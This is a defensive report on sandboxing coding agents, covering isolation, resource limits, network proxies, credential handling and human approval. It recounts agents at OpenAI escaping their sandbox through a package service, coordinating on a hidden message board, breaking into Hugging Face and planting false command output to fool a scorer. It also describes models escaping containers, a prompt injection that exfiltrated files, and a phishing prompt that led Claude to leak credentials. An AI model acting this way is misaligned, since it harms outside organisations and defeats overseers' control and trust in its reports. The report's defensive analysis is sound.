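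The scores also need testing. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the scale but notes that almost all the published scores came from reading documentation. The taxonomy comes with a program that a team can run inside its own sandbox to check what is reachable from there.

The isolation score measures how hard a boundary is to cross and doesn't account for what the agent can do without crossing it. Running the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in a microVM would have scored 4 for isolation, but with the same token and a network connection, the agent would still have deleted the database.

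For untrusted code, including generated code, SharedContext recommends isolation that scores 4. A container or kernel-enforced sandbox, which scores 2 or 3, is acceptable for code the user has reviewed. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Stage 2 exists to let the agent misbehave, so it calls for a virtual machine. At Stage 4, many researchers will choose a kernel-enforced sandbox because it is faster and needs less setup, but the tests will then run code that nobody has read on the same kernel as the researcher's other work.

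### Limits on processor time, memory and money

A command can make a laptop unusable without opening a forbidden file, by taking all the memory, filling the disk or starting new processes until the machine stops responding. File restrictions do not prevent this, so Linux has a separate feature called control groups. *AgentCgroup* (2026) explains that the kernel arranges processes in a tree of groups and applies limits down the tree. A new process starts in its parent's group, so the limits cover everything a command starts.

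For the bug fix, suppose the laptop has eight processor cores and 16 GiB of memory. The harness could put each test run in a group with these settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | `200000 100000` | In every 100,000 microseconds, the group gets at most 200,000 microseconds of processor time, the equivalent of two cores |
| `memory.high` | `3G` | Above 3 GiB, the kernel slows the group down and tries to recover memory from it |
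| `memory.max` | `4G` | If the group reaches 4 GiB and the kernel cannot recover enough memory, it kills processes in the group |
| `memory.oom.group` | `1` | When memory runs out, the kernel kills the whole group, so half a test run cannot carry on |
| `pids.max` | `256` | Once the group has 256 processes and threads, attempts to start more fail |

The tests can then use at most a quarter of the laptop's processor time and memory. Suppose a faulty test starts a process that copies itself, and every copy does the same. The number of processes doubles each round, so it reaches the limit of 256 after eight rounds, and the next copy fails. Without the limit, there would be over a million processes after 20 rounds.

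Limits that are too low can also stop commands that are working correctly. A test suite that would keep all eight cores busy for one minute takes at least four minutes on two cores. If the harness allows only three minutes, it will stop a healthy test run, and the agent may start looking for a bug that does not exist.

A compiler may use gigabytes of memory and a file read almost none, so one limit doesn't suit every command. *TideSand* (2026) describes a version of AgentCgroup's controller that sets `memory.high` separately for each action. File tools and light shell commands may add up to 256 MiB to what the sandbox already uses, package downloads may add up to 1 GiB, and other commands may use up to the sandbox's full limit.

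That controller also shares processor time by weight, with 150 for heavy commands and 50 for light ones. When one of each competes for the same processor, the light command gets 50 ÷ (50 + 150), or a quarter of the time. When the heavy command is idle, the light one can use the whole processor. Weights leave less capacity unused than a fixed limit does, but they reserve none for the researcher.

Control groups can limit how fast a command reads and writes the disk, but limiting how much space it fills takes a quota or a fixed-size workspace. Control groups also do not measure elapsed time, so the harness has to time the command and kill the group when time runs out. Killing the group also stops any processes the command left in the background, which might survive if the harness stopped only the first process.

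The harness also has to limit spending, because the kernel cannot measure the cost of calls to the model. Mini-SWE-Agent stops when it reaches a set limit on steps, cost or time, or when the model repeatedly produces badly formed requests. These limits can end an expensive loop, but they would not stop a single command from using up all the memory.

Resource limits have to be enforced from outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights inside could raise any limits it controls. On a Mac, which has no control groups, the researcher can run the agent in a virtual machine with a fixed amount of processor, memory and disk.

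None of this does much to protect the researcher's files. When Claude Code emptied the mirror folder, it deleted a file roughly every two milliseconds and finished in under two minutes. A ten-minute time limit would not have interrupted it, and a one-second limit would still have allowed about 500 deletions.

### Open doors and known flaws

An agent can escape a sandbox if the sandbox is misconfigured, if the kernel or the isolation software has a bug, or if a program outside the sandbox acts on something the agent wrote. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, February 2026) compares 14 sandbox products, from containers to microVMs, and finds a way for each type to fail.

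Misconfiguration is usually the easiest sandbox weakness to exploit. A user might give a container full privileges to make one tool work, or mount a folder from the host as writable. Another common mistake is to let the sandbox reach the Docker service, which runs on the host with far more access than the agent. The agent can then use Docker to do what the sandbox forbids. Claude Code has a setting that lets its sandbox run inside another container. Anthropic says this setting considerably weakens security and recommends it only where something else provides the isolation.

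SandboxEscapeBench, published in March 2026 by Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how well models exploit such weaknesses. It has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness deliberately left in place. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs each container, and six the kernel. The agent gets a shell in a container and has to read a file on the machine outside. That machine is a virtual machine, so an agent that succeeds is still contained.

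Each model had five attempts at every scenario, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Many attempts cost about a dollar. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The best models reliably exploited mistakes that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time on scenarios of medium difficulty, and no model succeeded on the two hardest levels.

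These results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. It had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so the improvement did not come from the model alone. Still, in all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, apparently because the agent had crashed it while trying to escape. Since at least one model can now solve every scenario, the benchmark is of little use for measuring how much better later models are.

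SandboxEscapeBench shows that a team should no longer expect agents to miss a known weakness in a container. During development, models also found four ways out that the researchers had not planned, two of which used default login credentials on the surrounding virtual machine. Because every scenario contained a weakness and the agent was told to escape, the benchmark does not measure how likely an agent is to escape from a well-configured container with current security fixes. It also did not test escapes from virtual machines.

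Installing security fixes promptly closes known flaws, but capable models can find new ones. TechRadar reports that the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 used a previously unknown flaw in a network proxy.

### Trusted programs that act on the agent's files

An agent can also get commands to run on the host without breaking the sandbox. The agent has to edit the workspace, so the sandbox lets it write there, but programs outside the sandbox read the same files. If one of those files specifies a program to run, the host may run it with the researcher's full access.

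In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven similar findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's coding tool Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) sorts them into four types.

| Type of failure | Findings | Products |
|---|---|---|
| A program outside treated project files as trusted configuration or code | 4 | Cursor, Antigravity |
| A command counted as safe because of its name, although its arguments could make it do more | 1 | Codex |
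| The sandbox could reach a privileged background service | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI |
| A Seatbelt profile permitted everything it did not explicitly forbid | 1 | Antigravity |

The programs in the first row were behaving normally. Editors routinely look for a project's Python interpreter, check its Git status and load its list of tasks. That was reasonable when the developer or a colleague wrote the files involved, but an agent can now write them after reading a stranger's instructions.

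Pillar lists the five findings outside Antigravity as fixed. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority, because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious repository. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of activity, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread. But Zed's developers describe the same weakness in their own editor, where a language server may compile and run code the agent has just written.

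Protecting known configuration files helps, but a list of protected names will miss some. In one of the Cursor findings, the sandbox protected the usual Git directory, but Git can keep its data in a directory with another name. Zed's developers describe how an agent could also replace a folder with a link after the user approves access to it but before the sandbox opens it, a gap of perhaps a few hundred microseconds. Zed detects the change and refuses to run the command.

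Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, and asking for approval when an agent changes a file that can start something on the host. The first measure is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone listing the dangerous files. A researcher can apply it by opening the agent's branch in an editor that runs inside a virtual machine.

In the most ordinary version of this failure, the agent finishes a bug fix inside the sandbox and the researcher then runs the tests in a normal terminal. The agent's code now has all the access the sandbox denied it, even though no product is flawed. The tests should also run inside the sandbox unless the researcher has first read every changed line.

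## What should an agent be able to reach over a network, and with which credentials?

An agent without a network connection can't send a key to a stranger or change another company's systems, but it also can't download the missing package or push the branch to finish the bug fix. The team therefore has to decide which destinations to open, what the agent may do at each one, and whose credentials it will use. Even limited access can be misused. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI turned a service meant for installing packages into a route to the internet and used it to break into another company.

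### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that limits on files and egress (traffic leaving the sandbox) work only together. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent can read the researcher's login keys and send them away. If the agent's file access is not limited, it can escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by adding a line to a shell's start-up file that later runs outside the sandbox with the laptop's full network connection.

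Each limit also reduces the harm from mistakes in the other. If the team forgets to block a folder of keys, commands can read the keys but have nowhere to send them. If the team allows a destination it shouldn't, the agent may have no secrets to send there.

### How a proxy enforces a list of destinations

A proxy is a program that makes network connections for other programs. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no ordinary network connection. They have only a local channel to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. When the package manager tries to download the missing package, the request goes through these steps:

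1. The package manager asks the proxy to connect to the registry's domain name.
2. The proxy looks for that name on its allow-list.
3. If the name is there, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions.
4. If it isn't, the proxy asks the user whether to allow the new domain.

Commands in the sandbox can't edit the list or stop the proxy, because both are outside it. A program that doesn't use the proxy can't connect to the network.

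The proxy's weakness is that it filters by domain name. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only passes data along can identify which domain a command contacts, but not what it uploads or whose account it uses. Claude Code lets a team substitute its own proxy with stricter rules, but writing and maintaining one is itself a risk. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors and other standard isolation tools in its products have been dependable, while an allow-list proxy it built itself failed.

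### Using a credential without handing it over

To push the branch, something has to prove to GitHub that the researcher has permission. Usually that is a token stored on the laptop, where the agent's commands may be able to read it. Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in Anthropic's cloud, keeps the token outside the sandbox and puts a proxy between Git and GitHub:

1. Git, running inside the sandbox, identifies itself to the proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose.
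2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the push is going to the branch configured for the session.
3. The proxy attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

The agent gets its branch pushed but never holds a credential that GitHub would accept. If injected text leads the agent to leak the inner credential, the thief still doesn't have the researcher's GitHub token.

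The proxy can also block requests that its token would permit. At PocketOS, a proxy that held the token and forwarded only requests about web domains would have blocked the request to delete the storage volume, and the agent would have found no token when it searched the laptop's files.

Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product, similarly keeps the user's Cowork login credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer permissions that lasts for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login.

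Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. The agent can still push harmful code to the permitted branch, and that push may start automatic jobs on the server. The proxy also has to parse each request in enough detail to determine whether it is permitted. This is fairly easy for Git, where a push names its branch, but a cloud provider may offer thousands of operations, and the team would have to choose which to permit. Finally, a proxy that holds many people's tokens is an attractive target, so it needs at least as much protection as the tokens did.

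### An allowed destination grants every function behind it

Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so the API's domain was on its allow-list. An outside researcher then reported a way to steal files through that domain. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved.

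The proxy had enforced its allow-list correctly. Anthropic concluded that it had mistakenly treated an entry on the list as permission to contact a destination, when an entry permits every function the agent can reach there. Here, permission to call the model included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. Keeping the user's credentials out of the sandbox did not prevent the upload, because the attacker had brought in a credential.

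Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, which runs inside the virtual machine. It inspects traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token. It also blocks requests that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, an agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

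Other common allow-list entries are just as broad. A team that allows a code-hosting site so that its agent can read documentation may also have allowed it to post public comments and create repositories. A package registry may accept uploads as well as downloads, and even a download request sends the registry a name that the agent chose. An entry made today may also cover functions that the provider adds next month. A more useful rule would specify the destination, the operation and the account, for example "push to this branch of this repository as this user".

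### When the user delivers the attack

A model's own judgement may offer little protection when a malicious instruction comes from the user. In a phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, which the employee did in Claude Code. The prompt read like a routine list of tasks, but one of the setup steps was to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

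That is 96%, compared with roughly 0.1% for single injection attempts on the benchmark Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.7. The models and tests may differ, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is that the user typed the request, while Anthropic's injection defences check for text that conflicts with what the user wants. The company says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. The 96% comes from one well-written prompt and isn't a general rate for phishing, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

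Preventing commands from reading the credentials file would have stopped this step, and so would an allow-list that excluded the outside address. A team should use both restrictions, because the Cowork attack shows that data can leave through an approved domain.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

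### The package service at OpenAI

The most serious published failure of egress control took place in OpenAI's research environment, where models are trained and tested. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. Many runs were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI gave agents access to an internally hosted package service, JFrog's Artifactory, so that they could still install software.

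This resembles security teams' common advice to let programs download packages from an internal copy instead of the public registry. But Artifactory could itself connect to the internet to fetch packages. Many runs also shared one Artifactory credential, which let agents write files as well as download them.

Agents began misusing the service during training, when they were stuck. On 8 May 2026, one was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note there asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were meant to work in isolation. The shared credential permitted all of this, so the agents didn't need a security flaw.

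By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. The same day, agents in an unrelated run reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, through a web cache they were allowed to use. They found six Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has found no connection between this incident and the July attack, but it is another example of broad access, because agents that were allowed to browse could in practice also write to other people's accounts.

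OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The training runs continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert about agents scanning the internal network, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
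| 5 July | An Artifactory outage caused by the agents' heavy use, with evidence that they had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service |

After the third warning, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. They could still connect to the same service, which still had internet access, and they had found different flaws in it.

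OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. Staff had identified the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July outage and decided whether to restart the service didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They repaired the service as if it had an ordinary security flaw, and the rebuild erased the first message board only as a side effect.

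### The attack on Hugging Face

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used the credentials, along with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, to run commands on its production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to administrator-level access to several clusters.

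By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server processes, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July update that the agents used two of these accounts to relay traffic or store data and only read from the other two.

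The attack did surprisingly little harm to Hugging Face's customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents had enough access to do much more damage, so the harm was limited more by what they were looking for than by security boundaries.

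Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several signals. The company cut off the intruders on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company couldn't identify the model. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers.

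OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. That day they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. It says no customer data or products were affected.

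### Why the agents kept going

Part of the explanation is that many agents had tasks they couldn't solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The benchmark's creators think 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The creators' estimate is higher than OpenAI's 22%, but both can be right because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it.

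Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI gave some models far more room to reason than its products allow, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. An agent that works longer has more chances to find the board even if its behaviour never changes, so this doesn't show that each extra step was riskier than the last. But OpenAI observed that agents turned to more extreme methods as they went on. Either explanation is a reason to limit how long a stuck agent can keep trying.

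METR and Redwood give the best account of the scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack spread quickly once it began. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. A few refused, and some of them wrote that the attack was unethical. Other agents recognised that it was outside their task but joined anyway.

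The accounts disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI initially thought so too. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, which Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* they had worked out within four hours. But the agents had read the benchmark's published paper and believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so many attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. METR and Redwood's explanation is probably closer to the truth, because they had the agents' written reasoning and Hugging Face did not.

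The same belief led agents to tamper with the records of their own work. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false command output that an agent had planted. The examples METR and Redwood found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but they are a good reason to record an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't write.

Three unpaid investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their findings. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. There was far too much material to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of it. The model made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice.

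### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first response was to deny all outbound traffic from the research environment, remove Artifactory from it and require every run to use a microVM. It also shut down the research model and deleted the 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

OpenAI is now reopening some access under stricter rules. High-risk runs can't access the internet, either directly or through another service, but they may use a store of saved web content when a task needs it. Separate layers at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster block their traffic, so a flaw in one shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. The restriction on indirect access is the most relevant to the incident, because the earlier rule only stopped agents from contacting the internet directly.

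OpenAI also now uses a program to monitor the reasoning and actions of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. The program alerts staff to serious problems, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, they would probably have paused the evaluation after the alert of 27 June.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the monitors may do less well on unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

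### A new threat, or poor segregation?

OpenAI calls the incident a critical shift in security and the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking systems without authorisation. It argues that defenders have long relied on the limits of human attackers, who need direction, get tired and can follow only a few leads at once. Hundreds of agents can work in parallel, share what they find and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

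Some security specialists see less that is new. Elastic, which sells tools for detecting attacks, describes the path through Hugging Face as "familiar" and says that its existing rules already watch for this sort of behaviour. A commenter on Hugging Face's website wrote that human testers already use every technique involved. Neither source is strong, since Elastic has a product to sell and the other is a single comment. Schneier, a well-known security writer, compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped and spread across the internet. There is also some suspicion of OpenAI's motives. The security expert Marcus Hutchins described its first announcement as public relations first and an apology second, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

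OpenAI's own report gives stronger evidence of poor segregation than its critics do. Agents that needed to download packages could also write to the service. Runs that should have been separate shared a credential. The service could reach the internet on behalf of agents that were forbidden to reach it themselves, and OpenAI reconnected it after finding that agents had taken it over. An engineer could have objected to each of these decisions without knowing anything about AI. OpenAI says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege and isolation matter as much as ever.

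But ordinary good practice would not have been enough at every point. The flaws in Artifactory were previously unknown, so OpenAI couldn't have closed them by installing updates promptly. The agents also found a new way out within about a day of the evaluations resuming, which left almost no time to notice a mistake. Poor segregation let them escape, and they were skilled and numerous enough to do it quickly. A team designing a sandbox should therefore assume that agents will find a flaw in any service they can reach, and consider what they could do once they control it. If Artifactory had held a fixed set of packages and had no connection to the internet, the agents would have gained much less by taking it over.

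### Similar incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. The earliest was in April (Willison, 2026), so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

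These models could reach real systems without breaking out, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfiguration in an environment run by another company. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. This gave them some reason to think their targets weren't real. A false statement about the network may be worse than none, because it can lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

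The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July, ten of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI says it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

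| Organisation | Intended access | How agents reached outside systems | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Packages only, through an internal service | Flaws in that service | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic | None | A misconfigured environment run by another company | Anthropic reviewed old runs after OpenAI's announcement |
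| AISI | The open internet | The connection they had been given | AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic |

The rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006 (about 0.004%) covers a huge range of evaluations in which a model might have got online, while AISI's rate of ten in 122 (8%) covers one difficult challenge with the internet open throughout. In all three cases the developers had also switched off safeguards that their products use, to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent fixing a bug would attack a stranger's systems.

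They share some features that could matter in everyday work. AISI's agents, like OpenAI's, sometimes believed that their task had no legitimate solution, in AISI's case because of mistakes in the instructions. One of AISI's agents also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but only after three days of unauthorised activity. It now intends to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

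### A network policy for the bug fix

The researcher's agent needs far less access than any of these agents had. A reasonable policy gives each step its own destination, operation and credential, and blocks everything else.

| Need | Destination and permitted operation | Credential | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the missing package | Download from an internal store of chosen packages, which has no internet connection while the agent is working | None, or a read-only one issued for this run | The package's installation code may be malicious, but it runs inside the sandbox |
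| Push the branch | Push to one branch of one repository, through a Git proxy | A session credential inside the sandbox and the real token outside | The branch may contain a secret or harmful code, or start automatic jobs |
| Call the model | The harness contacts the provider from outside the sandbox | The harness keeps the key, and commands can't read it | Anything the agent reads may go to the model's provider |

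The option in the first row takes the most work, because somebody has to fill the store and keep it current. A small team might instead use a proxy to the public registry and limit it to downloading named versions. This access is still much narrower than general internet access, but the proxy has a connection to the outside, as Artifactory did, and a flaw in it could open the same kind of route.

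Sometimes the store won't have a package the agent needs. The agent that left a note asking for a protein database file was in much the same position. The instructions should say that the agent can stop and report what is missing, and the harness should end the run after a few failed attempts. The person who adds the package can check it first, and the agent can then carry on without any wider access.

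## How much protection does human approval give?

At Stage 4, the agent fixing the test must ask a person for approval before it installs the missing package and again before it pushes the branch. This helps only if the person can recognise a harmful request and is still reading the requests by the fiftieth. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught about one dangerous command in seven.

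### Four ways to involve a person

A person can approve every action, approve only actions that fall outside a set boundary, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its logs afterwards. Many teams will combine these.

| Arrangement | What the researcher does during the bug fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Answers a prompt for every edit and every test run | There are so many prompts that attention falls |
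| Approving exceptions | Answers prompts only for steps such as the installation and the push | Nobody reviews what happens inside the boundary |
| Watching and interrupting | Follows the commands as they run and stops the agent if it goes wrong | The harm may be complete before the researcher reacts |
| Reviewing logs | Reads the record after the agent has finished | The review comes too late to prevent anything in that run |

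When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before every write, command or network connection. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. It then added the sandbox, where commands run without a prompt, so that users mostly approve exceptions. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut prompts by 84%.

Experienced users tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of their sessions run entirely on automatic approval, and experienced users intervene only a little more often than new ones. If that is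 right, the extra interruptions replace only a small part of the checking that approval prompts used to require.

A person watching an agent must also react quickly. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. Watching gets harder as agents write longer commands, and harder still when one person runs several agents at once.

### Why a 93% approval rate is not an error rate

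Anthropic's telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. The approval rate alone doesn't establish that few users read the prompts.

Suppose users approve 930 of 1,000 requests and refuse 70. If five requests were dangerous and users refused all five, they made no dangerous mistakes. If 50 were dangerous and users approved them all, the prompts gave no protection. The approval rate is 93% in both cases. Telling them apart would require knowing how many requests deserved refusal, which Anthropic hasn't published.

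The rise to 97% is equally hard to interpret, because newer models may propose fewer bad commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently do object to some things they are asked to approve. This comparison is more useful, but people may reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way, and the gap therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

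Measuring how much protection human approval gives would take a study in which the researchers know whether each request should be approved. Experts could label a large random sample of real prompts, with the full context of each session, and compare their labels with what the users did. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a large sample might contain only a few. Researchers could instead plant dangerous requests in otherwise ordinary sessions and count how many the users approve. They should also count how many harmless requests users refuse, because a user who refuses everything would catch every planted request.

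### What happened when researchers planted bad requests

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 testers work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

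That fall is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also had nothing to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful than these testers for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

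People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In a second group, a model let routine actions through and passed the rest to the person. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

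| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model first, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that someone had already checked the action. Yan assigned some extra participants to this group after the random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison.

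In the group with a model, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the person. Any that went ahead did so because a person approved them.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants blocked about 60% of bad actions while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, and the session took only about 11 minutes. Seven in 18 requests were bad, so participants had good reason to keep looking for them. Anthropic's testers met one bad request in a long run of harmless prompts, which is closer to a developer's normal day. The two studies also used different kinds of bad action. Buying insurance for $12 was outside the task, but some participants may have been happy to have it.

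### What a reviewer has to see

Many approval prompts don't give users enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The prompt to install the missing package likewise names the package but leaves out the installation script.

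A reviewer who sees a complete and accurate command can still be misled if the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can tell that the request should be refused only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original restriction.

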